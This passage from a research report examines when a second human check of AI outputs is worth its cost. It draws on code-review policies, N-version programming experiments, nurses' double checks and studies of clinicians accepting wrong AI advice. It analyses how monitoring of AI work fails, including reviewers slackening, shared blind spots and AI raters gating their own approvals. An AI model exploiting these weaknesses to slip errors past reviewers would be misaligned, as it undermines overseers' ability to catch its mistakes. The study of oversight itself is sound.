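The value of the check changes a great deal with the AI's error rate and the size of the loss. With m still at 40%, and before subtracting false alarms, it is:

| Chance of a wrong output | Loss per uncaught error | Value if q = 30% | Value if q = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £2,000 | £12 | £28 |
| 1% | £2,000 | £2.40 | £5.60 |
| 0.1% | £2,000 | £0.24 | £0.56 |
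| 5% | £200,000 | £1,200 | £2,800 |
| 0.1% | £200,000 | £24 | £56 |

As the AI improves, fewer second checks are worth their cost. When 1% of the quotes are wrong, the weaker colleague saves £2.40 per quote but causes false alarms that cost £4.95, so the firm would lose money even if the colleague worked for free. But a check can still be worth more with a better AI if the errors it catches would cause large enough losses. The check in the last row is worth twice as much as the one in the first, although the AI is fifty times more reliable.

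The table assumes that people check equally well however rare the errors are, which is probably wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where losses are high, cites evidence that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the first checker's miss rate doubled to 80% when errors fell to 1%, the weaker colleague's check would be worth £4.80 instead of £2.40. But the colleague would be looking for rare errors too, so q would probably fall.

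A check can also give useful information and still cost more than it saves. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested seven AI models on 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test an unreliable partner. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 scenarios. In one scenario, the test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models paid for it.

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for chains of AI agents that build on each other's output. A stricter check is worth using only if its extra cost is no more than the extra loss it prevents. In this model, checking removes only the errors an agent inherits from earlier steps. If most errors come from the agent's own work after the check, even a perfect check of its inputs does little to reduce errors.

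### Who ties review to risk

Hospitals had this debate before AI agents existed. ISMP, an American institute that works to prevent medication errors, argued in *Independent Double Checks* (2019) that a few well-placed double checks do more good than many. It recommends against requiring them for every high-alert drug or vulnerable patient. One of its examples is a cancer patient's body surface area, which nurses use to work out the dose. The prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists may all have calculated or checked it already, while nobody has checked that the drug is due on that day of the treatment cycle. Another check of the surface area would find very few errors, so the second person should check the day instead.

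Official guidance on AI also ties human review to risk. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also recommends human approval where an error would have serious consequences, such as before an agent deletes critical records. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, calls continuous human oversight of all agent work impractical at scale. It suggests human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

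The EU's AI Act requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Its two-person rule for biometric matches applies this idea, since the recital justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match.

Apart from that rule, these texts mostly concern whether a human should approve an action, and leave open whether the approver should be someone other than the actor. IMDA's example of good practice is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. It can read files freely but needs approval from the developer using it to edit them or run commands. The guidance therefore clearly supports matching human checks to the stakes, but gives much less support to bringing in a second person when the stakes are high.

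### Rules for skipping human review

Some software companies have published rules on which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe one of the most detailed sets. Many of Meta's AI-written changes come from runbooks, which are preset instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. For a runbook's changes to skip human review:

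- The runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, and people must rarely have reversed or rejected its changes.
- A machine-learning model must rank the change among the safest 50% for runbooks with a strong record, or the safest 20% for others.
- An AI reviewer must find no sign of risk and be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe.
- The change must not touch open-source code or code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

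The track record is an estimate of p, and the excluded areas are a rough guide to L. Changes that went through the system caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But the system selects the safest changes, so the lower rate doesn't show what human review of them would have caught.

Other companies rely more on where a change is made. Mirage's *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* lists files that handle things like login tokens, customer encryption and database changes. If a pull request touches any of them, a person other than its author must approve it. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, describes a similar policy at Rewind, which backs up business data, and warns against judging a change's risk by its size. Twelve lines that add an index to a table of fifty million rows can lock the table and stop the service, while 3,000 lines of automatically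 regenerated code may be almost harmless.

The third position would leave minor outputs to the actor, but several of these rules go further. At Meta, some AI-written changes go live without any person checking them. Rewind keeps a human actor, since an engineer must merge any change an agent wrote and is then accountable for it. Not every company accepts risk tiers. At the payments company Airwallex, a person reviews every change, and an engineering director said in Built In's *How These Tech Teams Ship Faster Without Compromising Quality*, "We make no exceptions, even for code by AI agents."

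### Unknown risks

Critics object that nobody knows p or L when deciding whether to check. An AI system's error rate varies by task and can change with each new model. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points out that estimating this rate generally requires cases in which people have verified the right answer, for example in a pilot study. An organisation that stops checking low-risk outputs also stops collecting this evidence.

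Harm is even harder to predict. In an example from Adams and colleagues, their risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 40% of incident-causing changes would be among those the model scored as less risky. The added detection q is also uncertain. In the hospital studies that ISMP lists, second checkers caught between 15% and 100% of errors, so the value of a check could vary more than sixfold.

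Supporters can reply that the rule needs only rough figures. If the weaker colleague's check costs the building firm £10 per quote, it saves money when more than about 4% of the drafts are wrong, ignoring false alarms. With a loss of £200,000, that threshold falls to about 0.04%. The firm needs to know only whether its error rate is above the threshold, which is often obvious when the loss is very large or very small. The reply is weaker for the many cases in between.

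### Who sets the stakes

The person who judges the risk may also be the one acting on the output, who wants to get on with the job. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose how carefully to check an AI's output. They weigh their own effort against their own loss from a failure, which can be much smaller than their employer's. If the employee at the building firm would bear only £200 of the £2,000 loss, a check worth £12 to the firm is worth £1.20 to the employee. It is then rational for the employee to skip the check, even without automation bias. In the model, a tiny difference in how well workers detect errors can also make them stop checking altogether.

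This argument is mathematical and doesn't draw on observations of people at work, but the conflict of interest also arises between companies and regulators. A proposal to amend the AI Act would have let providers leave a system out of an EU database if they themselves judged it exempt from the high-risk category. The EU's data protection bodies advised against this because it would undermine accountability, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*.

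One remedy is to set the rules in advance and protect them from the people they constrain. At Mirage, any change to the list of high-risk files needs human approval, and Rewind has a similar safeguard. But fixed lists are crude, and the invoice-rounding mistake from the earlier example could easily be in a file nobody had listed.

AI can judge each case, but the cyber security agencies advise that an agent's designers or operators, not the agent itself, should decide when it needs approval. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that teams at Anthropic can approve their own launches if its model Claude rates the security risk as low enough. This may be compatible with the agencies' advice if people set the threshold and a separate copy of the model makes the rating, but a blind spot shared by the copies could affect both the work and the decision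 to check it.

### Many small errors

A rule applied to one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up across many outputs. *Flow-by-Flow* describes an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

If checking one quote costs more than it saves, then checking 10,000 similar quotes does too, so a large total doesn't by itself refute the cost rule. The objection is stronger when errors make each other worse. The same false assumption can appear in thousands of patches, and several minor weaknesses can together let an attacker into a system. In such cases, the loss from a single error on its own understates L. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that these hidden risks will accumulate as the cost of AI work falls faster than the cost of checking it, because companies will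 be under pressure to use unverified outputs.

Organisations can manage AI outputs as a whole as well as individually. Meta limits how many changes a runbook can make in a day, with limits ranging from 10 to 2,000, and can pause automation that causes incidents.

### Random audits

Supporters of the third position can partly answer all three objections with random audits, in which someone else checks a sample of the outputs that would otherwise skip the second check. The share of sampled outputs in which the auditor finds an error is an estimate of how often errors get past the first checker, so nobody has to guess p and m separately. The estimate will be too low if the auditor also misses errors. In a 2001 study cited by ISMP, pharmacists randomly checked finished prescriptions waiting for collection and found an error rate of 4.2%.

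Audits also discourage people from understating risk, because they can't tell which outputs auditors will check. If auditors check 5% of changes, a developer who labels ten risky changes as safe has a 40% chance of having at least one checked.

Companies differ in which automated approvals they audit. People at Anthropic review a sample weighted towards riskier code. This finds more serious problems, but the auditors must correct for the weighting to estimate the overall error rate. Mirage reviews every AI-approved change in a weekly audit, which speeds up merging but saves much less of the reviewers' time. IMDA recommends auditing the human approvers as well, since people who almost never reject anything, or who respond very quickly, may be approving without reading.

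Small audits reveal little about rare errors. If a perfect auditor checks 150 random outputs and finds nothing wrong, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of all outputs are wrong. To be equally confident that fewer than one in 10,000 is wrong, the auditor would have to check about 30,000 outputs and find no errors. An audit also usually comes after the output has taken effect. The building firm can still correct a wrong quote if the customer hasn't accepted it, but a hospital can't take back a fatal dose, so it has to check dangerous drugs before a nurse gives them.

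## How much a second human checker adds

Experiments with programmers, control-room operators, image inspectors and nurses help explain why q, the share of the first checker's misses that a second checker catches, varies so much.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose two people check the same outputs, each catches 70% of the wrong ones, and either can reject an output. If their misses are unrelated, the second person catches 70% of the 30% that the first missed, which adds 21% of all the wrong outputs and brings the total to 91%. Cymek (2024) works through the same example in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. A third such checker would raise the total to 97.3%, but Cymek warns that people who repeat each other's work are rarely independent.

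If the first checker catches a share d of the errors, the pair catches

d + (1 − d) × q

With d at 70%, this gives:

| Added detection (q) | Errors the pair catches |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 30% | 79% |
| 50% | 85% |
| 70% | 91% |

An organisation that expects 91% and gets 79% has paid for a full second check and received less than half of the improvement.

This can happen even if the second checker works carefully and doesn't know the first checker's verdict, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half the errors are so obvious that everyone catches them, and the other half are so subtle that each person catches only 40%. Each checker still catches 70% overall. But everything the first checker missed is subtle, so the second checker catches only 40% of it, and the pair catches 82% of all errors.

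Testing the two people separately wouldn't reveal the problem, since both would score 70%. To measure q, an organisation has to give both people the same outputs, including some with known errors, and count how many of the first person's misses the second person catches.

False alarms also add up when either person can reject an output. If each independently rejects 10% of the correct outputs, the pair rejects 19%. Here it helps if the two make the same mistakes, because the pair then rejects only 10%. If the checkers are independent, rejecting an output only when both object would cut false alarms to 1%, but the pair would catch only 49% of the errors, fewer than either person alone.

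### Separate work, shared mistakes

Engineers have tried to make errors independent by having people work separately. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write their own version of the same program. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are unrelated, they will fail together about once in a million runs.

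In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

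Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right results in more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that unrelated failures would have produced about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem without copying each other. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student handled only one of these cases. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever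 the second did. Two programs that failed independently at those rates would have less than a 1% chance of failing together even once in a million tests.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may remove unusual slips more easily than common misunderstandings. If the same is true of human checking, a colleague with similar training would often miss the errors that get past a first checker.

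The students were writing programs, not reviewing them, so the experiment supports this only by analogy. Knight and Leveson concluded that extra versions may improve reliability less than the theory of independent failures predicts, but the experiment doesn't show that extra versions are useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote failed 131 times on average, compared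 with 387 for single programs. About two thirds of the groups never failed.

Mixing different AI models helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups whose programs all came from the same model achieved less than 30%.

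A separate checker is therefore most useful when they are likely to understand the problem differently. Working in a different office doesn't ensure this, just as attending different universities didn't ensure it for the students.

### Less effort in pairs

Social loafing can also reduce what a second checker adds. Psychologists have observed it in tasks as simple as clapping and pulling a rope. According to the research Cymek reviews, it is stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, and when one person's work duplicates another's. A routine double check can easily meet all three conditions.

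*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, a 2016 conference paper by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, describes an experiment in which 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to check an automated system's decisions against the raw data. Half of the participants were solely responsible for this task, and the others believed they shared it with a partner. Those working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 decisions, while those who believed they had a partner fully checked 85. Over the session, the number of full checks rose among those working alone and fell slightly among the others.

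The two members of a pair together checked 125 decisions, not significantly more than one person working alone. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The automated system also never made a mistake, so the researchers measured how often people checked but not how many errors they caught.

Cymek's later study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), did include failures. Some participants monitored an automated system alone while doing other tasks, and others shared the monitoring with a partner. Cymek told some pairs that only their joint performance would count, and others that each person would get individual feedback afterwards. Pair members who expected no individual feedback each made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even together they did no better than one person. Pair members who expected individual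 feedback each performed about as well as people working alone, so together they found more failures than one person did.

Whether a 25% drop cancels the benefit of a second person depends on how well people check alone. If a lone checker catches 70% of the errors, two people who each catch a quarter fewer (52.5%) would together catch about 77%, assuming their misses are unrelated. If a lone checker catches 95%, two people with the same drop would together catch only about 92%. With this much loafing, adding a second person makes things worse only if a lone checker would catch more than about 89% of the errors.

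The earlier *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* also found that participants who shared the task made fewer checks and were more likely to miss unexpected failures, and that expecting individual feedback reduced this effect. For an organisation, this means recording what each checker found, since a joint signature doesn't show who missed what.

Larger groups may do worse than pairs. Cymek and colleagues describe a model by Sagan, who studies nuclear security, in which social loafing lowers each person's reliability by about 15% whenever someone joins. In this model, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

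Flight simulations also cast doubt on the benefit of a second person. In another experiment in the NASA report, Skitka gave 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone a similar flight task, again with six unannounced events and six wrong directives. The pairs made about as many errors as the students working alone. Across both groups, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directives.

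In each pair, only the pilot pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the instruments but also worked through multiplication problems, and so was not a dedicated checker. Warning students about automation bias in advance helped more than adding a co-pilot. Students who received the warning followed 2.59 wrong directives on average, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, although they missed just as many unannounced events. Displaying "Verify" with every directive had no effect.

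Mosier, Skitka and others ran a parallel study with professional pilots. According to Skitka's report, it included only two-person crews. It therefore shows that automation bias persists in professional crews, but not how they compare with pilots working alone. Later papers nonetheless cite it as evidence that crews do no better than individuals.

### Checking one after the other

In code review and most other office work, the second person checks after the first has finished and may know the result. Cymek and Manzey (2022) tested sequential checks, with and without the first person's verdict visible to the second, in a simulated chemical plant where participants also had other tasks. As Cymek summarises the results, neither person slackened when the second couldn't see the first one's verdict. When the second person could see the verdicts of a highly reliable partner, they checked much less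 and found fewer defects. The first person still didn't slacken, perhaps because a colleague would see their work. Pairs found more defects than people working alone under both arrangements.

Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the other tasks. Participants searched 320 grainy images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. Only 32 contained an E. A coloured frame warned participants when they were taking too long. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. Their computers weren't actually connected, and Cymek combined the results afterwards.

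In the first experiment, 60 participants made independent checks and showed no social loafing. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Two people working alone would find about 64% between them if their misses were unrelated, so the pairs did slightly better than independence predicts. The averages imply that second inspectors found about 42% of the targets that first inspectors had missed, close to the 46% they found of all targets, so their results were almost independent of the first inspectors' results.

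Pairs also raised more false alarms than people working alone, 3.0 compared with 1.6 over the whole set of images, and spent about twice as long on each image, 15.3 seconds compared with 8.0. A single inspector given twice as long might also have found more targets, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the second person and how much from the extra time. An organisation choosing between a separate verifier and more time for the actor would need to know this.

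In the second experiment, with 57 participants, the second inspectors could see marks that appeared to come from their partner. Cymek scripted these marks to be correct for the first 240 images and then stop, so all nine targets in the last 80 images were unmarked. The second inspectors found an average of 3.05 of these nine targets, about the same as the 3.21 found by people working alone. They spent less time per image than the first inspectors (7.0 seconds against 8.9), but not significantly less than people working alone. They also raised fewer false alarms than people working alone (0.4 against 1.6), which suggests that they needed to be more certain before adding a mark.

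Pairs found 67% of the targets in those last 80 images, similar to the first experiment. But Cymek calculated this figure by combining the second inspectors' finds with those of first inspectors whose marks they had never seen, so it doesn't show how well a primed checker corrects a partner's actual mistakes.

Cymek suggests that primed checkers slackened more in the chemical plant because they had other work to do, though the experiments also differed in other ways. If Cymek is right, laboratory studies that give people only one task will make primed checks look more effective than they are in practice. Developers and nurses also have other work. Developers usually review a colleague's patch between their own tasks, and nurses are often called away while checking.

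How carefully the second person checks also depends on the first checker's reputation. In a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs, which Cymek describes, people checked a document that someone else had already checked. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first checker had been highly reliable, but not if that person had been less reliable. A second check may therefore add little if the person doing it trusts the first checker completely.

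The first checker can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's marks covered about 95% of the defects but missed five near the end. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

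q was about 66% for those who saw the robot's marks, compared with 84% for those who didn't. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board, took their time and said they had tried hard. The researchers suspect that the students who saw the marks moved the mouse over the boards as thoroughly as the others but paid less attention to what they saw. Viewing time and scroll records would therefore be poor evidence that a person has checked an AI's work carefully.

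### Double checks on hospital wards

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence from everyday work, because nurses in many countries must check certain medicines in pairs. In 2016, researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of them. Its policy stated that the two nurses should not tell each other what they expected to find, and included a flow chart explaining each step.

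The nurses almost always involved a second person, but that person rarely checked independently. Only 36 of the 3,563 doses, or 1%, had an independent check. Another 92.5% had a primed check (for example, one nurse told the other the name of the drug). The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

Primed checks had no detectable benefit when hospital policy required them. The researchers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. They counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for wrong timing, and one dose could involve several errors. The difference in error rates remained statistically insignificant after they adjusted for characteristics of the patients, nurses and working conditions. There were too few independent checks to show whether those would have worked better.

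For other medicines, double checks were optional, and nurses chose them for about a quarter of the doses. Doses with a double check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. Nurses may be good at judging when they need help. But they were also more likely to ask for a check when they weren't multitasking, so calmer working conditions could explain some of the difference. The researchers adjusted for this and other factors, but an observational study can't rule out every such explanation.

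Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time spent looking for someone. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 nursing hours a day and cost roughly 2.7 million Australian dollars a year. Under the cost rule, a check with a q close to zero is a loss whatever the stakes, because it takes time and prevents almost no errors.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip double checks and what might help. Nurses skipped checks because they were interrupted, had too much work, worked in crowded medication rooms, couldn't find a colleague or thought the risk was low. Reminders, training with feedback and audits based on barcode records increased compliance, but few studies had evaluated them well. A signature shows only that a second nurse took part, so higher recorded compliance may just mean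 more primed checks, in which the first nurse tells the second what to expect.

Other evidence on medication checks is mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double checks with fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses double-checked. None of the 13 examined whether double checks reduced harm to patients. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that double checks helped in a simulation but still missed many errors. Seven of the 21 pairs of nurses assigned to double-check identified the planted errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs assigned to single checks.

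A randomised trial published in March 2026 is the most direct test so far of independent double checks. It put 82 nurses from two children's hospitals through two-hour simulations in pairs. Each pair prepared some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double checks, in random order. The researchers had planted errors for them to find. The last column of the table shows what a pair would catch if two nurses performed as they did alone and their misses were unrelated:

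| Nurses | Errors caught with a single check | Errors caught with an independent double check | Expected if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Overall, the double check gave about half the improvement that two independent checks would have given. If the first nurse checked as well as when working alone, the second caught about a third of the errors the first missed. This is close to the example in which q is 30% and the pair catches 79%. The nurses were not supposed to share information, so priming is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. Some of it is probably due to errors that were hard for everyone, and some to social loafing.

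Experienced nurses came close to the independent figure, while less experienced nurses gained nothing from a double check (their rate was lower with one, but the drop was not statistically significant). The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which suggests that they relied on the colleague who would check after them. First inspectors in Cymek's laboratory experiments didn't do this. The nurses' behaviour supports the worry that a contributor will check a patch less carefully if a maintainer will also review it.

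A double check added about five minutes to each set of medicines, which could be worthwhile for experienced staff handling dangerous drugs. For beginners, the trial gives more support to improving their own checking than to adding a second person. But the trial was fairly small, and comparing staff by experience divided it into even smaller groups, so other hospitals should repeat the comparison before writing separate rules for beginners and experienced staff.

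### When errors are rare

Errors were also much more common in the simulation than in many real checks, because they were planted. The nurses had 640 chances to catch an error in 1,160 doses. Someone who finds an error every few minutes has good reason to keep looking. By contrast, Cymek notes that a radiologist who reads screening mammograms sees only three to five cancers per 1,000 women.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Studies cited by Cymek have found it in breast screening and among newly trained airport security staff. One plausible explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a problem.

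Cymek's own experiments fit this pattern but don't prove it. In the first experiment, people working alone uncovered almost 90% of the image area and still missed 60% of the targets. Each target had been found by several participants, so none was impossible to see. Cymek attributes the misses to both the rarity of the targets and the time pressure, but didn't vary how rare the targets were, so the experiments can't separate the two causes.

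This effect could weaken human checks as AI improves. Suppose an AI system gets 100 of every 1,000 outputs wrong, and a checker misses 30% of these errors. The checker stops 70 errors, and 30 get through. If a better system gets only ten wrong, but the checker misses 60% of them, six get through. Fewer errors get through because the AI makes fewer, but the checker reads just as many outputs to stop four errors instead of 70.

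A second checker who sees only what the first has accepted faces even rarer errors. Assume that the better system's first checker still catches 70% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct outputs. Of the 894 outputs that pass, three are wrong, which is about as rare as cancer in breast screening. This rarity and the knowledge that a colleague has already approved every output both give the second checker reason to expect no errors. Checking all the original outputs without knowing the first verdicts could weaken that expectation, but the second checker would have to read more outputs.

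Threats are rare in airport baggage, so screening software projects images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags to give screeners something to find more often. A software company could plant known faults among the patches that its reviewers see. This would also give each reviewer an individual score, which reduced social loafing in Cymek's experiments. If two people checked the same planted faults, the company could measure q directly.

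Planted errors take up reviewers' time, and someone must remove every one before the code goes live. A hospital could use them safely only in a simulation, because a nurse might act on one and give a patient the wrong dose. Planted errors must also resemble the AI's real mistakes. If they are easier to spot, reviewers will score well on the test and continue to miss the real errors.

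## Whether clinicians catch wrong AI advice before acting on it

A doctor who reads an AI system's diagnosis and then treats the patient both verifies the output and acts on it. Researchers have recently given doctors AI advice that was sometimes wrong and measured how it affected their decisions. The results help show how large m, the share of wrong outputs that a first checker accepts, can be among people with years of professional training.

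### Errors planted for trained physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The course covered what the models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

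Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary for doctors, calls the errors clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians named three possible diagnoses for each case, with the findings for and against each one. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received the flawed advice.

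Physicians whose AI advice contained planted errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice did not. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the most likely diagnosis alone, physicians scored 76.1% with planted errors and 90.5% without.

These averages understate the effect, because the first group also had three cases with unaltered advice. If all six cases were equally hard, and both groups did equally well on the unaltered ones, the first group scored about 62% on the three cases with planted errors. The drop was probably even larger among those who read the recommendations, since the flawed advice could not mislead anyone who ignored it.

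CSET's proposal for user standards might lead to qualifications like the 20-hour course, which did not prevent the damage. But everyone in the trial had taken the course. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial therefore can't show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have done worse.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so it compares bad advice only with good advice and can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. But the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another experiment in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without any.

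### How much experience helps

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, tested whether experienced doctors are better at resisting wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested rating for each image and believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

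| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners, but they still gave the wrong rating more often than the right one. The AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, not how a real product affects them. No patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The ten correct suggestions may also have made the radiologists less vigilant, much as a reliable first checker did in Conte and Jacobs's experiment.

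Experts did better in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), reading each scan once with the AI's marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the marks, but only 23% with them. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each group made only 30 of these readings with the marks and 30 without, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the experts.

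Experience may help less when the AI overlooks something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez cites, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI failed to flag was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. These working specialists made the same kind of errors of omission as Skitka's students. The researchers deliberately included far more AI errors than a screening service would see.

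The doctors who gain most from AI advice may also be the least able to check it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians diagnosed rare blood disorders better when they saw a model's list of possibilities, while specialists did not improve. The gains shrank markedly when the model's answers were biased. A specialist would therefore check the advice better than a junior doctor in such cases, but the junior doctor is often the one treating the patient and has more reason to ask the AI.

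### Whether explanations expose errors

The American rule on decision support software assumes that clinicians can judge a recommendation if they can review the basis for it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested how far this depends on what the software shows them. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and asked for a diagnosis in the radiologists' own words. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats, including any mistakes the model had made:

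| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy of the AI's first choice | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no AI | Wrong diagnoses they followed | Correct diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with brief reasons | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% | 75–88% |
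| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% | 91–94% |

The ranges arise because Spitzer and colleagues reported cases with sound and faulty explanations separately. For the ranked list, "followed" means the radiologist gave the diagnosis listed first.

The list was the worst format for catching errors. Radiologists who saw it followed most of the wrong diagnoses and also rejected more of the correct ones. Doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete, so a doctor stops looking for a sixth.

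The researchers also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice the AI's mistakes. Their figures show this advantage over the list, but not over a diagnosis with almost no explanation. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed 30% of wrong diagnoses, about the same as the group given almost no explanation. Those who saw the reasoning did better overall partly because the AI was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and partly because they accepted more of its correct answers. The reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for the quality of the advice, but the advantage was not significant when the researchers kept only the cases on which every format was right or every format was wrong.

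The study of rare blood disorders supports the same conclusion, since adding step-by-step reasoning to the model's biased answers did not restore the physicians' gains. A plausible but false explanation may even make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check independently. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot, but checking a paragraph of reasoning about a rare infection takes much of the knowledge needed to make the diagnosis.

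### Advice during the consultation

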